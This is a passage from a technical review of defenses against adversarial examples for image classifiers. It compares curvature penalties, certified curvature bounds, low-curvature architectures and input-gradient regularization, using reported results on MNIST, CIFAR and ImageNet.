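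Ma and colleagues suggest that SOAR may have overfitted to attacks on the cross-entropy loss, may rely partly on gradient masking, or may use an approximation that is too inaccurate at this radius. SOAR did better at 4/255, keeping 52.64% accuracy against the logit-ratio attack, although adversarial training still reached 60.11%. They argue that SOAR is not a failed defense, because a gradient-free attack would have reduced its accuracy to zero if it relied on masking alone. Some of the robustness does seem real, but FOAR, which has no curvature term, kept 27.56% against the attack that left SOAR with 18.25%. At 8/255, adding curvature to the penalty improved accuracy against PGD but lowered actual robustness.

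### From curvature to a guaranteed distance

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation shorter than some distance changes the prediction. Qin and colleagues' inequality would give such a proof if one knew the true γ, but a search gives only a lower bound on γ, and a proof needs an upper bound on curvature everywhere an attacker can go. RobustBench accepts networks with certificates but focuses on defenses without them.

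Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, start from f, the logit of the correct class minus that of a rival class. The network changes its answer in favor of the rival where f = 0, so the distance to an error is the smallest ‖x − x₀‖ among the points where f(x) = 0, with x₀ the original image. Since f can bend in any direction, this is hard to compute directly. They instead fix a number η and minimize, over all x,

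½‖x − x₀‖² + ηf(x)

The second term is zero on the boundary, so the minimum over all x cannot exceed half the squared distance to the boundary. Every η thus gives a lower bound on the distance. Finding the minimum is normally as hard as the original problem, but it becomes easier if the eigenvalues of the Hessian of f lie between a negative number m and a positive number M at every input. The Hessian of the expression is the identity matrix plus η times the Hessian of f, so it has no negative eigenvalue when η is between −1/M and −1/m. The expression is then convex, and simple descent finds its global minimum. The certificate is the largest lower bound given by any η in that range. If the minimizing point lies on the boundary, it is provably the closest adversarial example for that rival class.

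This curvature is measured on the logits, without the softmax. Scaling all the logits by a constant scales f, m and M equally, so the certificate does not change. Unlike the SOAR penalty, the certificate therefore cannot improve just because the network has become more confident.

To get m and M, Singla and Feizi write the Hessian of a logit as a sum with one term per hidden layer. Each term depends on how strongly the input affects the layer, how strongly the layer affects the logit, and how sharply the activation function bends. They bound the first two factors using the norms of the weight matrices and the third using the largest second derivative of the activation function. The method needs smooth activations such as sigmoid or softplus, so it does not directly apply to ReLU networks. The bound is loose for deep networks because it multiplies the norms of successive weight matrices as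 if every layer stretched the same direction.

Training can penalize this bound, since it depends only on the weights. Singla and Feizi did so on MNIST with fully connected sigmoid networks of 1,024 units per layer, and certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. For the networks in the last column, they also trained on worst-case images, which they found with the same duality argument.

| Layers | Clean, ordinary | Clean, penalty | Certified, ordinary | Certified, penalty | Certified, penalty and attacked images |
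|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.37% | 98.08% | 54.17% | 83.53% | 95.59% |
| 3 | 98.37% | 97.71% | 0.00% | 88.33% | 94.99% |
| 4 | 98.39% | 97.41% | 0.00% | 89.61% | 93.41% |

After training with the penalty alone, without attacked images, at least 83% of test images have no adversarial example within the radius. Masking cannot explain that figure. The zeros in the ordinary column are less informative, because failing to prove that a network is robust does not show that it is fragile. For the ordinary three-layer network, the average guaranteed distance was 0.25 with CROWN, a certificate based on bounds on slope, and 0.07 with the curvature certificate. With the penalty, these distances rose to 0.40 and 1.08. Most of the apparent increase under the curvature certificate therefore reflects a tighter proof, but the guarantee also improved under CROWN.

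The penalty doesn't isolate curvature either. The bound contains the squares of the same products of weight norms that limit the slope, so lowering the bound also makes the logits less steep. Singla and Feizi also report that networks adversarially trained with PGD but without the penalty had highly curved logits. This does not contradict the flattening that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw, because Singla and Feizi measured curvature differently. They took the largest eigenvalue across the test images and did not divide by the slope, so one extreme image or a larger logit scale can raise their result.

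At a larger radius of 1.58, training with both the penalty and worst-case images gave two-, three- and four-layer softplus networks certified accuracies of 69.79%, 57.78% and 53.19% on MNIST. The best competing methods, which pass ranges of possible values through the network layer by layer, reached about 45% at each depth and had much lower clean accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the certified accuracies were 54.39%, 53.4% and 49.6%, compared with 48% to 49% for the competitors. The certified accuracy of the penalized networks fell with depth on both datasets, which is a drawback because harder images tend to need deeper networks.

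### Bounding curvature layer by layer

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, extended this approach to networks with several outputs, convolutions and residual connections. They also replaced the iterative search for a certificate with a formula. For a lead f over the rival class, a gradient norm s at the image and a curvature bound L, no perturbation shorter than

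(√(s² + 2Lf) − s) / L

can change the answer in favor of the rival. The smallest value over all the wrong classes is the certified distance. This is the lower bound of Theorem 1 from the CURE paper, with the logit lead in place of the loss margin and a bound on curvature everywhere in place of the eigenvalue at the image. Those two changes turn an approximation into a guarantee. For the linear classifier, where the logits have no curvature, the formula gives the true distance before and after the weights are tripled, whereas Theorem 1, applied to the loss, overestimated it both times.

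The curvature bound comes from a rule for two functions applied one after the other. In the ℓ2 norm, it says that

curvature of the whole ≤ (curvature of the first × slope of the second) + (curvature of the second × squared slope of the first)

where each slope or curvature is a maximum over all inputs. Applying the rule one layer at a time gives a bound for the whole network. The squared slope means that no one can get a good curvature bound out of this rule without also limiting slope. If every layer has a slope of at most 1, the curvature bound for the network is simply the sum of the layers' curvature bounds and does not blow up with depth. Entesari and colleagues also tighten the bounds by keeping one of the two points in the definition fixed at the image, since what matters is how the gradient changes from there.

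One study penalized a curvature bound during training on CIFAR-10 and certified the robustness of three small networks in the ℓ2 norm. CRM, an earlier method, uses slope bounds to enlarge certified distances, and SLL builds a network from layers whose slope is at most 1.

| Network and training | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
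| Convolutional, ordinary | 0.7 million | 79.95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Convolutional, CRM | 0.7 million | 58.57% | 36.25% | 18.36% | 7.37% |
| Convolutional, curvature penalty | 0.7 million | 61.15% | 49.53% | 33.36% | 16.95% |
| SLL | 1 million | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| SLL and curvature penalty | 1 million | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |
| Fully connected, ordinary | 4 million | 61.89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
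| Fully connected, CRM | 4 million | 60.63% | 42.73% | 24.75% | 12.6% |
| Fully connected, curvature penalty | 4 million | 62.1% | 52.09% | 40.8% | 29.17% |

The two SLL rows come closest to testing curvature separately from slope, because the architecture limits the slope in both. Adding the curvature penalty lowered clean accuracy by four points and raised certified accuracy at every radius, by up to 5.1 points. But some of that gain may come from a tighter proof rather than a more robust network. A slope certificate uses one worst-case slope, while the curvature certificate also uses the gradient at each image, which may be much smaller than the worst case.

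For a separate fully connected network with 56.19% clean accuracy, the certificate proved robustness at a radius of 0.14 for 47.16% of the test images, while the network classified 48.46% correctly under PGD. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies between these two figures, which are 1.3 points apart. For the CURE and LLR networks, the published evidence gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

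These proofs confirm that the geometric conditions are sufficient for robustness. If the correct class has a large enough lead and the logits have a gentle slope and small curvature everywhere, there is no adversarial example nearby. The proofs don't show whether robust networks must have low curvature. The convolutional network also lost 19 points of clean accuracy, and still had a certificate at radius 0.42 for only one image in six. By comparison, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested in the ℓ2 norm had clean accuracies of 88% to 91% and accuracies of 66% to 73% under AutoAttack at the larger radius of 0.5, though without any proof of robustness.

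## Low-curvature networks: separating curvature from slope

CURE, LLR and SOAR all act on the slope of the loss as well as its curvature, so the robustness they produce could have come from either. All three also compute their penalties at shifted images, close to points that an attacker might choose. Srinivas and colleagues (NeurIPS 2022) avoided both problems by building networks whose layers bend very little, training them without shifted images, and measuring slope and curvature separately.

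### Curvature relative to slope

The norm of the input Hessian grows and shrinks with the scale of the loss. Robust networks usually have small gradients, and small gradients tend to come with small Hessians, so a robust network with a small Hessian may be no closer to linear than a fragile one. Srinivas and colleagues wanted a measure that could identify a network with low curvature and a steep slope, so they divided one norm by the other:

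C(x) = ‖H‖ / (‖g‖ + a tiny constant)

Here ‖H‖ is the spectral norm of the Hessian, its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, and the constant prevents division by zero. C is the normalized curvature, and its inverse is a distance. If C is 100 and the Hessian stays constant, a step of 0.01 in the most curved direction changes the gradient by as much as the gradient's own length.

The team proved that if C stays below K everywhere within a distance r of the image, the gradient norm can grow by a factor of at most e^(Kr) over that distance. Adding up the slope along the way limits the damage an attacker can do:

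increase in loss ≤ ‖g‖ · (e^(Kr) − 1) / K

When Kr is small, this is about ‖g‖r(1 + ½Kr), so removing all the curvature still leaves ‖g‖r.

The paper presents this result as showing that low curvature is "necessary" for robustness, but an upper limit on the damage shows only that low slope and low curvature together are sufficient. Adding a ripple of the form sin(1000x)/1000 to a loss can change its second derivative by up to 1,000 but never changes the loss by more than 0.002, so high curvature does not by itself imply large damage.

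Normalization also corrects for the scale of the loss but not for the scale of the logits. For the two-class linear classifier, C equals p‖w‖, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. For a point at distance 2 from the boundary, halving a weight vector of length 1 lowers C from 0.88 to 0.37 without moving the boundary.

*Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) later used normalized curvature to compare a network that has max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch, with one that doesn't. The network with max-pooling was more robust and had lower normalized curvature. This is a correlation between two networks, whereas Srinivas's team deliberately changed the curvature.

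### A penalty that uses no images

Their penalty comes from a rule about layers. For two one-dimensional functions applied in turn, f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)), the chain rule gives

f″/f′ = f₁″/f₁′ + (f₂″/f₂′) · f₁′

When one function is applied to the output of another, the normalized curvature of the combined function is at most the inner function's normalized curvature plus the outer function's normalized curvature times the inner function's slope. With more layers, the bound is a sum in which each layer's normalized curvature is multiplied by the slopes of all the layers before it. The slopes of later layers cancel out, which is why a network can be steep without being curved. For real networks, the team proved a similar bound with an extra factor for the width of each layer. They dropped this factor because they wanted to minimize curvature and did not need its exact value.

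Linear layers have no curvature, so the bound depends on how sharply the activation functions bend and how much the linear layers stretch their inputs. Srinivas and colleagues used a separate component to control each.

For the activation functions, they started from the softplus unit, log(1 + exp(βx))/β, whose normalized curvature is at most β. A small β makes it almost straight, but it also shifts the output upwards. At x = 0 the unit outputs 0.69/β, and a stack of n softplus units outputs log(n + 1)/β, which is enormous when β is small. The team's centered softplus subtracts the shift:

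s₀(x) = (1/β) · log((1 + exp(βx)) / 2)

This function outputs 0 at 0 for every β. It approaches the line x/2 as β approaches zero and a ReLU as β grows. Each layer has its own β, which training adjusts like any other parameter.

To control stretching, they divided the weights of each convolutional or fully connected layer by the layer's spectral norm, so that no layer lengthens any vector. The same treatment failed for batch normalization, which rescales each channel of a layer's output by a running estimate of its standard deviation. Networks with that constraint diverged or did not train. The team therefore allowed each batch normalization layer to stretch by up to a factor γ, which is at least 1 and also adjusts during training. The complete penalty is

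λ₁ · (sum of all β) + λ₂ · (sum of all log γ)

The second sum is the logarithm of the product of the γ values. The team summed the two parts because the products in the original bound grow exponentially with depth. They chose the largest weights λ₁ and λ₂ that did not reduce clean accuracy.

The penalty depends only on the network's parameters. It never evaluates the network at a shifted image, so any effect it has on robustness cannot come from resembling adversarial training. Training is also faster than with CURE or adversarial training, at about 160 seconds per epoch compared with 500. The ordinary network took 100.

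The bound applies to the logits, but the softmax adds curvature to the loss. An appendix to the paper claims that the normalized curvature of the loss is always lower than that of the logits. A linear classifier is a counterexample, since its logits have zero curvature and its loss does not. The paper's analysis of the Hessian suggests reducing the softmax curvature by penalizing the gradient norm, because logits that change more slowly with the input produce less of it.

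### Flat but steep networks on CIFAR-100

The main experiment used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. It compared the ordinary network with the low-curvature design, a penalty on the gradient norm at the clean image, and both together. It also tested CURE, adversarial training, and an earlier method that combines softplus units with weight decay. The table gives averages over two runs, with slope and curvature measured on test images and ℓ2 PGD as the attack.

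| Network | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | Normalized curvature | Clean | PGD, 0.1 | PGD, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low-curvature | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 77.3% | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 1,053 | 70 | 77.4% | 38.0% | 16.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Low-curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 42.7% |
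| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 116 | 76.5% | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% | 45.0% |

The low-curvature network has about a quarter of the ordinary network's normalized curvature and a slightly steeper slope, but its robust accuracy at radius 0.2 is only 1.6 points higher. The softplus network reached the same curvature by a different method and gained 0.1 points. At these radii, lowering curvature without lowering slope barely improves robustness.

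Lowering the slope improves robustness far more than lowering curvature. The gradient penalty raised accuracy at radius 0.2 by 22 points. It also cut normalized curvature from 271 to 89, so it isn't a pure test of slope, but that drop cannot explain the gain because two networks with even lower normalized curvature gained almost nothing.

Curvature does matter once the slope is gentle. Adding the low-curvature design to the gradient penalty raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points at radius 0.05, 2.3 at 0.1, 3.8 at 0.15 and 4.6 at 0.2. The slope was slightly steeper with the design, so a gentler slope can't explain the extra robustness. The gain also grows with the radius, as expected from a quadratic term. This is the experiment's best evidence that curvature has an effect of its own.

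In the table, CURE more than halved the slope, to the same value as the gradient penalty, and was about as robust, although its normalized curvature was higher. Most of CURE's robustness here therefore seems to come from reducing the slope. This experiment does not replicate the original CURE experiment, though, because the CURE penalty lowered clean accuracy by less than a point here and by more than ten points in the original.

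Adversarial training remained the most robust method at every radius. It beat the combined network by 2.3 points at radius 0.2, even though its normalized curvature was two and a half times as high. Its slope was a little gentler, but the table doesn't show whether that explains the difference.

These results are limited to small perturbations. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.2, spread evenly over an image, changes each pixel by less than 1 on the scale of 0 to 255, and the usual benchmark radius for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. The adversarially trained network is a weak baseline because its training used only three-step attacks of radius 0.1. Small radii also make slope matter more relative to curvature, whose contribution grows with the square of the distance. Curvature might account for a larger share at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

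The main table uses PGD, but the paper also tests targeted Auto-PGD and Square Attack, without stating the radius.

| Network | Auto-PGD, targeted | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.1% | 52.9% |
| Low-curvature | 23.7% | 52.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 50.3% | 64.7% |
| Low-curvature and gradient penalty | 52.5% | 64.7% |
| CURE | 50.1% | 63.5% |
| Adversarial training | 55.2% | 66.9% |
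| CURE and gradient penalty | 60.8% | 67.4% |

Auto-PGD shows the same pattern as PGD. Against Square Attack, the low-curvature design gave no more robustness than the gradient penalty alone, so its benefit may be smaller than the PGD results suggest. CURE with an added gradient penalty was more robust than the adversarially trained network under both attacks, though its clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower. This suggests that the baseline could be improved.

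Used alone, the centered softplus lowered normalized curvature to 57 and the constrained batch normalization lowered it to 66, both slightly better than the complete design. Normalizing the convolutional weights alone raised it to 359, presumably because the batch normalization layers made up for the lost scale. That step takes the most computation, and a ResNet-18 seems not to need it. The complete design also separated curvature from slope on SVHN, where it cut a ResNet-18's normalized curvature from 78 to 25 while the gradient norm went from 2.6 to 2.9. The paper gives no robust accuracy for the SVHN networks.

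### Flatness at the image and flatness around it

The low-curvature network may have stayed fragile for a different reason. A Hessian describes the loss only very close to the image. If the ordinary network's normalized curvature of 271 stayed constant away from the image, the gradient would change by its own length within a distance of 0.004, a fraction of the smallest radius tested. Lowering β in a softplus unit makes the bend wider and gentler, but the unit's slope still goes from 0 to 1. The design may therefore have spread the same change in slope over a longer distance, lowering the curvature at the image without making the loss much more linear over the distance an attacker covers.

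Srinivas and colleagues have partial evidence against this. They added random noise of length 0.001 to 0.1 to images and measured how much the gradient changed relative to its size. It changed about ten times less in networks with both penalties than in ordinary ones. This stability matters for maps that use gradients to show which pixels influenced a prediction, since a map is unreliable if tiny changes to the image alter it. But random noise mostly misses the few directions in which the loss curves most, which are the ones an attacker uses.

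*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compares a gradient penalty with adversarial training on ImageNet, using a Swin Transformer, a recent type of image network. On clean test images, the two networks had the same average gradient norm, 0.31, and almost the same normalized curvature, 2.15 and 2.17, compared with around 10,000 for an ordinarily trained network. Yet the adversarially trained network was more robust, with 56.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, against 51.6% for the network trained with the gradient penalty.

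The curvature of the network with the gradient penalty rose sharply compared with that of the other network between a clean image and its attacked version, followed by its slope and its loss. Its linearity error, averaged over random points within the radius, was also 2.3 times as large. The paper suggests that the gradient penalty may overfit to clean images. Measurements at the clean image can therefore distinguish fragile networks from robust ones but miss the difference between two robust networks.

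### Slopes on training images and on new ones

A network might also be flat around its training images and steep around new ones. Srinivas and colleagues compared training and test images and found that gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times as large on test images. The paper's formula divides the difference by the test value, which can't give a result above 1 when the test value is larger. The reported numbers make sense if the team divided by the training value instead. In that case, the gradient norm was nearly 13 times as large on test images for the ordinary network and 21 times as large for the low-curvature one. But normalized curvature differed between training and test images by only 2.5% for the ordinary network and 13% for the low-curvature one.

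The team left the cause to later work. A simple cause, illustrated by the linear classifier, may be that networks are more confident on the images they trained on. Suppose the weights have length 1, and p is 0.999 on a training image and 0.95 on a test image. The slope of the loss, (1 − p)‖w‖, is 50 times as large on the test image, and the Hessian is 48 times as large, while the normalized curvature p‖w‖ falls only from 0.999 to 0.95. Because the classifier is linear, none of these differences come from a bend in it. A large gap in slope can therefore reflect the ordinary gap between training loss and test loss, and normalized curvature can be stable because it is the ratio of two quantities that shrink together.

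The ratio of test slope to training slope was 12.3 with the gradient penalty and 12.8 without it, so the penalty seems to have lowered the slope by about the same factor on test images as on training images. The slope was still far steeper on test images.

### Low-curvature activations in adversarial training

The gap between training and test images is a particular problem for adversarial training because, late in a long run, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images while it falls on test images. This is called robust overfitting. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, tested whether activation functions with lower curvature prevent it. They adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs at 8/255, changing only the activation function, and measured each function's curvature by its largest second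 derivative. The table lists the ReLU baseline first, then the four smooth functions in order of decreasing curvature. All figures are accuracies under PGD.

| Activation | CIFAR-10, training | CIFAR-10, test | CIFAR-10, test, stopped early | CIFAR-100, test | CIFAR-100, test, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 82.5% | 49.3% | 51.1% | 18.8% | 25.9% |
| LiSHT | 92.3% | 47.2% | 50.3% | 18.6% | 22.5% |
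| GELU | 65.5% | 49.3% | 50.2% | 21.6% | 26.3% |
| Mish | 57.0% | 49.2% | 49.6% | 24.3% | 25.9% |
| SiLU | 56.2% | 48.9% | 49.4% | 24.3% | 25.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test accuracy shrinks from 45 points with LiSHT to 7 with SiLU. Almost all of this reduction comes from lower training accuracy, since test accuracy stays between 47% and 49%. Low curvature helps more on CIFAR-100, where a fully trained SiLU network beats a fully trained ReLU network by 5.5 points. But stopping the ReLU run at its best point, judged on held-out images, gives 25.9% accuracy, 1.6 points better than the fully trained SiLU network. A low-curvature activation therefore recovers most, but not all, of what early stopping gains.

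Reducing the gap did not require a smooth activation function. Leaky ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope changes from k to 1, so a larger k means a smaller bend. Raising k from 0 to 0.5 reduced the gap from 33 points to 4, again mostly by lowering accuracy on the training images.

Singla and colleagues argued from Theorem 1 of the CURE paper that less curved activations should make networks more robust, because they lower the top eigenvalue of the input Hessian. They confirmed on test images that the eigenvalue dropped, but robustness on CIFAR-10 did not increase. With the activation x · sigmoid(βx), whose largest second derivative is β/2, robust test accuracy rose from 45.2% at β = 0.5 to 50.6% at β = 10. The networks with more curved activations were therefore more robust in this experiment, although they did not report the networks' slopes.

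Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) later found that robust accuracy is highest when the activation has an intermediate amount of curvature. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, they trained networks with three related families of activations, including the same x · sigmoid(βx), and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255. Robust accuracy peaked when the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10, for two architectures, three versions of adversarial training and both CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a maximum second derivative of 7 gave 54.8%, compared with 51.4% for ReLU and 48.1% for SiLU (which the paper calls Swish). Each setting had a single run, but the result agrees with the 2021 series, in which the best network, with β = 10, has a maximum second derivative of 5.

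Yu and colleagues argue that nearly straight activations leave a network with too little capacity, while very sharp ones make the loss change quickly as the weights change. This explanation does not concern input curvature. They measured the second effect in weight space, and only on networks that had ordinary training. Their results show that flattening the activations has a drawback, but not how much flattening of the input landscape would be best.

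### Equal smoothness, unequal robustness

Yang and colleagues, whose LLR networks fell far short of the originals, compared training methods with a measure that combines slope and curvature. They searched the permitted region around each test image for the point x′ that maximizes

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞

where f is the vector of network outputs, and averaged the result over images. A low value means that the outputs change slowly over the whole region, so the measure does not share the Hessian's weakness of describing a single point. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy under 10-step PGD at a radius of 0.031. TRADES appears with its highest penalty weight.

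| Training | Clean, test | Robust, training | Robust, test | Change in outputs, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 425.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 25.3% | 21.3% | 28.5 |
| LLR | 91.4% | 26.6% | 22.1% | 94.7 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% | 26.2 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 13.1 |

The gradient penalty made the outputs almost as smooth as adversarial training did, but the network was only half as robust. On a subset of ImageNet, the outputs of a network trained using TRADES with a low penalty weight changed 2.4 times as fast as those of the network trained with the gradient penalty, yet its robust accuracy was higher, at 79.9% compared with 62.1%.

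The likely reason is a small margin, meaning a small lead for the correct class over the others. A network with low confidence can have smooth outputs and still have margins so small that even a slow change causes an error. Yang's team did not report margins, but the gradient penalty had the lowest clean accuracy in the table, which fits this explanation.

Yang's team says the gradient penalty and LLR generalize better than adversarial training, because the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images was about 4 points with those two methods and 50 with adversarial training. As with the SiLU networks, the gap is small because robust accuracy on the training images was low.

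The team added dropout, which switches off random units during training, to four robust training setups on each of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. In the six comparisons that used TRADES or SVHN, the outputs became smoother on test images and robust accuracy rose by as much as 8 points. In the other two, adversarial training and a related method on CIFAR-10, the outputs became less smooth and the networks slightly less robust. Smoothness and robustness moved together in all eight comparisons, so smoothness predicts robustness well within one training method, though poorly between methods.

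Yang and colleagues also proved that a classifier can in principle be smooth without losing accuracy if images from different classes are far enough apart. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in the ℓ∞ norm, nearly seven times the attack radius. Suppose that every pair of images from different classes is at least 2r apart. For each class, let the classifier output the distance from the input to the nearest image of that class, divided by r, and predict the class with the smallest output. At any image, the correct class has an output of 0 and the others have at least 2. A perturbation smaller than r changes each output by less than 1, so the correct class still has the smallest output. The classifier is therefore perfectly accurate and robust to these perturbations, but constructing it requires knowing all the images that each class could contain,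 and the proof doesn't show how to train a network to behave this way.

The construction limits slope but not curvature. If each class is a finite set of images, the distance to the nearest one forms a cone around each image, with the image at the tip. The slope changes abruptly there, so no second derivative exists. The classifier is still robust at every image, so robustness does not logically require low curvature. Whether trained networks can be robust without low curvature is an empirical question.

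## Penalizing the gradient on unperturbed images

On CIFAR-100, a penalty on the gradient norm at the clean image made a network far more robust than a low-curvature design did. It is also the simplest penalty in the family, because it requires no attack, search or neighbouring point. An ℓ∞ attacker can raise a linear loss by at most ε‖g‖₁, where g is the input gradient, so shrinking g should protect the network wherever the loss is nearly linear. But for years, researchers considered the penalty much weaker than adversarial training. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Adrián Rodríguez-Muñoz, Tongzhou Wang and Antonio Torralba of MIT attribute much of this weakness to the activation function.

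### From better generalization to a defense

Penalizing the input gradient is about two decades older than the work on adversarial images. Drucker and Le Cun (1992) used it in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* to help networks do better on new data. They reasoned that a small change in an input should not change the output, so they added a term to the training loss that penalizes the network's input gradient. Their training method, double backpropagation, runs backpropagation once to get this gradient, then again through the calculations of the first run to find how the gradient's size depends on the weights.

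Drucker and Le Cun noticed that the method produced smaller weights, which kept the units in their linear region more of the time. So a penalty on slope can also lower curvature, at least with the S-shaped activation functions common at the time. Those functions are nearly straight around zero and bend further out. A ReLU instead has its kink at zero, and shrinking its input leaves the kink just as sharp relative to the slope.

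Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, penalized the squared ℓ2 norm of the input gradient as a defense. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a set of letters in many fonts. Their networks resisted adversarial images designed to fool other networks well, and at large radii they generally did better than networks trained on FGSM images. Attacking the regularized networks directly still worked. For the multi-step attacks, Ross and Doshi-Velez stopped reporting accuracy because the altered digits often looked like the digit the attacker was aiming for. In a pilot study, 11 participants mistook 16.4% of the MNIST digits altered to fool the regularized network for the attacker's target, compared with 2.0% of those altered to fool an ordinary network. This is evidence about what the network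 had learned, but it doesn't measure robustness at a fixed radius.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, explain why researchers distrusted the gradient penalty. No one had made it competitive with multi-step adversarial training, and several defenses that aimed for small gradients had turned out to mask them. In a ReLU network, the loss can rise steeply a short distance from an image where the gradient is tiny. Double backpropagation also took too much computation for large networks.

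They addressed the theoretical worry with a bound much like that of Qin and colleagues. Let ℓ₀ be a level of the loss below which the network is always correct, and let ω(ε) be the largest amount by which the loss exceeds its linear prediction at any image within distance ε. No perturbation of size up to ε causes an error if

ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖ + ω(ε) < ℓ₀

where ‖g‖ is the norm that matches the attacker's limit, such as ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ attacker. Training on the ordinary loss lowers the first term and the penalty lowers the second, but nothing in an exact gradient penalty directly limits the third.

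To avoid double backpropagation, Finlay and Oberman estimated the slope from two loss values:

((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h)²

Here d is a vector of length 1 along the gradient, or along its sign for ℓ∞ attacks, and h is 0.01. Training needs only one ordinary backward pass to find d and another to update the weights. The estimate also includes the departure from linearity over the distance h, so the penalty lowers ω(h) as well. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a step of 0.01 along the gradient's sign changes each value of a CIFAR-10 image by only about 0.05 on the scale of 0 to 255. The loss still became much straighter over longer distances. By a sampled estimate, ω at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 was 1.80 in an ordinary network and 0.02 in one trained with a strong penalty, the same as after adversarial training at 8/255.

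On CIFAR-10, they attacked 1,000 images with four attacks, one of which uses no gradients, and counted the best result for each image. The table gives accuracies for ReLU networks trained with a penalty on the squared ℓ1 norm of the gradient.

| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
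| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

Finlay and Oberman call the penalty competitive and say adversarial training does better by about five points. Against attacks of radius 8/255, the network trained on attacks of radius 2/255 beats the penalized network by that margin, and it was also more accurate on clean images. The network trained at radius 8/255 beats the penalized network by nearly 13 points.

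They also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in 34 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for ordinary training. With the stronger of two penalties, its top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true label is among the five most probable) was 89.7% on clean images, 47.2% at radius 2/255 and 4.1% at 8/255. An ordinary network's was 9.8% at 2/255. They did not compare it with an adversarially trained network, because training one on ImageNet would have taken too long. Training with the penalty was therefore feasible on ImageNet, but it gave little robustness at the radii that researchers usually test.

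### A transformer trained only on clean images

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues returned to the exact gradient and to double backpropagation. For each image they minimize

0.8 · ℓ(x) + 1.2 · ε‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖₁

with ε = 4/255, which they divide by 0.225 to match the scale on which the network receives its pixel values. The norm is not squared, so the second term is proportional to the most that an attacker could add to a linear loss. With equal weights, the sum would be a first-order approximation of the loss on FGSM examples. The ratio of 1.2 to 0.8 makes the penalty act as if the radius were 6/255.

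Three-step PGD training takes eight passes through the network per batch, because each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass, as does the weight update. The gradient penalty takes five, and ordinary training takes two. In timed runs on the same eight graphics cards, a batch took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, 63% of the 2.94 seconds it took with adversarial training.

Rodríguez-Muñoz's team started with an ordinarily trained checkpoint of a base-size Swin Transformer, trained it for another 100 epochs, and tested it on ImageNet with AutoAttack.

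| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training, 3 steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalty gave 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 4/255, with slightly higher clean accuracy. The gap in robust accuracy was 4.5 points at 4/255, 1.2 at 2/255 and 0.4 at 1/255, as expected if the slope at the image causes most of the damage over short distances and curvature adds more over longer ones. But the team trained the baseline only at 4/255 and acknowledged that adversarial training at a smaller radius might have widened the gaps at 1/255 and 2/255. Under 100-step PGD, the gap grew with the radius but stayed below ten points up to 32/255.

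Raising the penalty weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowering the loss weight to 0.6 increased robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy to about 76.2%. The trade-off is already unfavorable, and a stronger penalty on the same quantity seems unlikely to close the gap.

Gradient masking also produces small gradients, so checking for it matters more here than for most defenses. Doubling the number of AutoAttack steps lowered accuracy by 0.02 points, and adding the attacks that the standard version leaves out lowered it by 0.08 points. The gradient-regularized network had 63.6% accuracy on PGD images computed on the adversarially trained network and 54% on PGD images computed on itself, so its own gradients were more useful to an attacker. These checks make serious masking unlikely.

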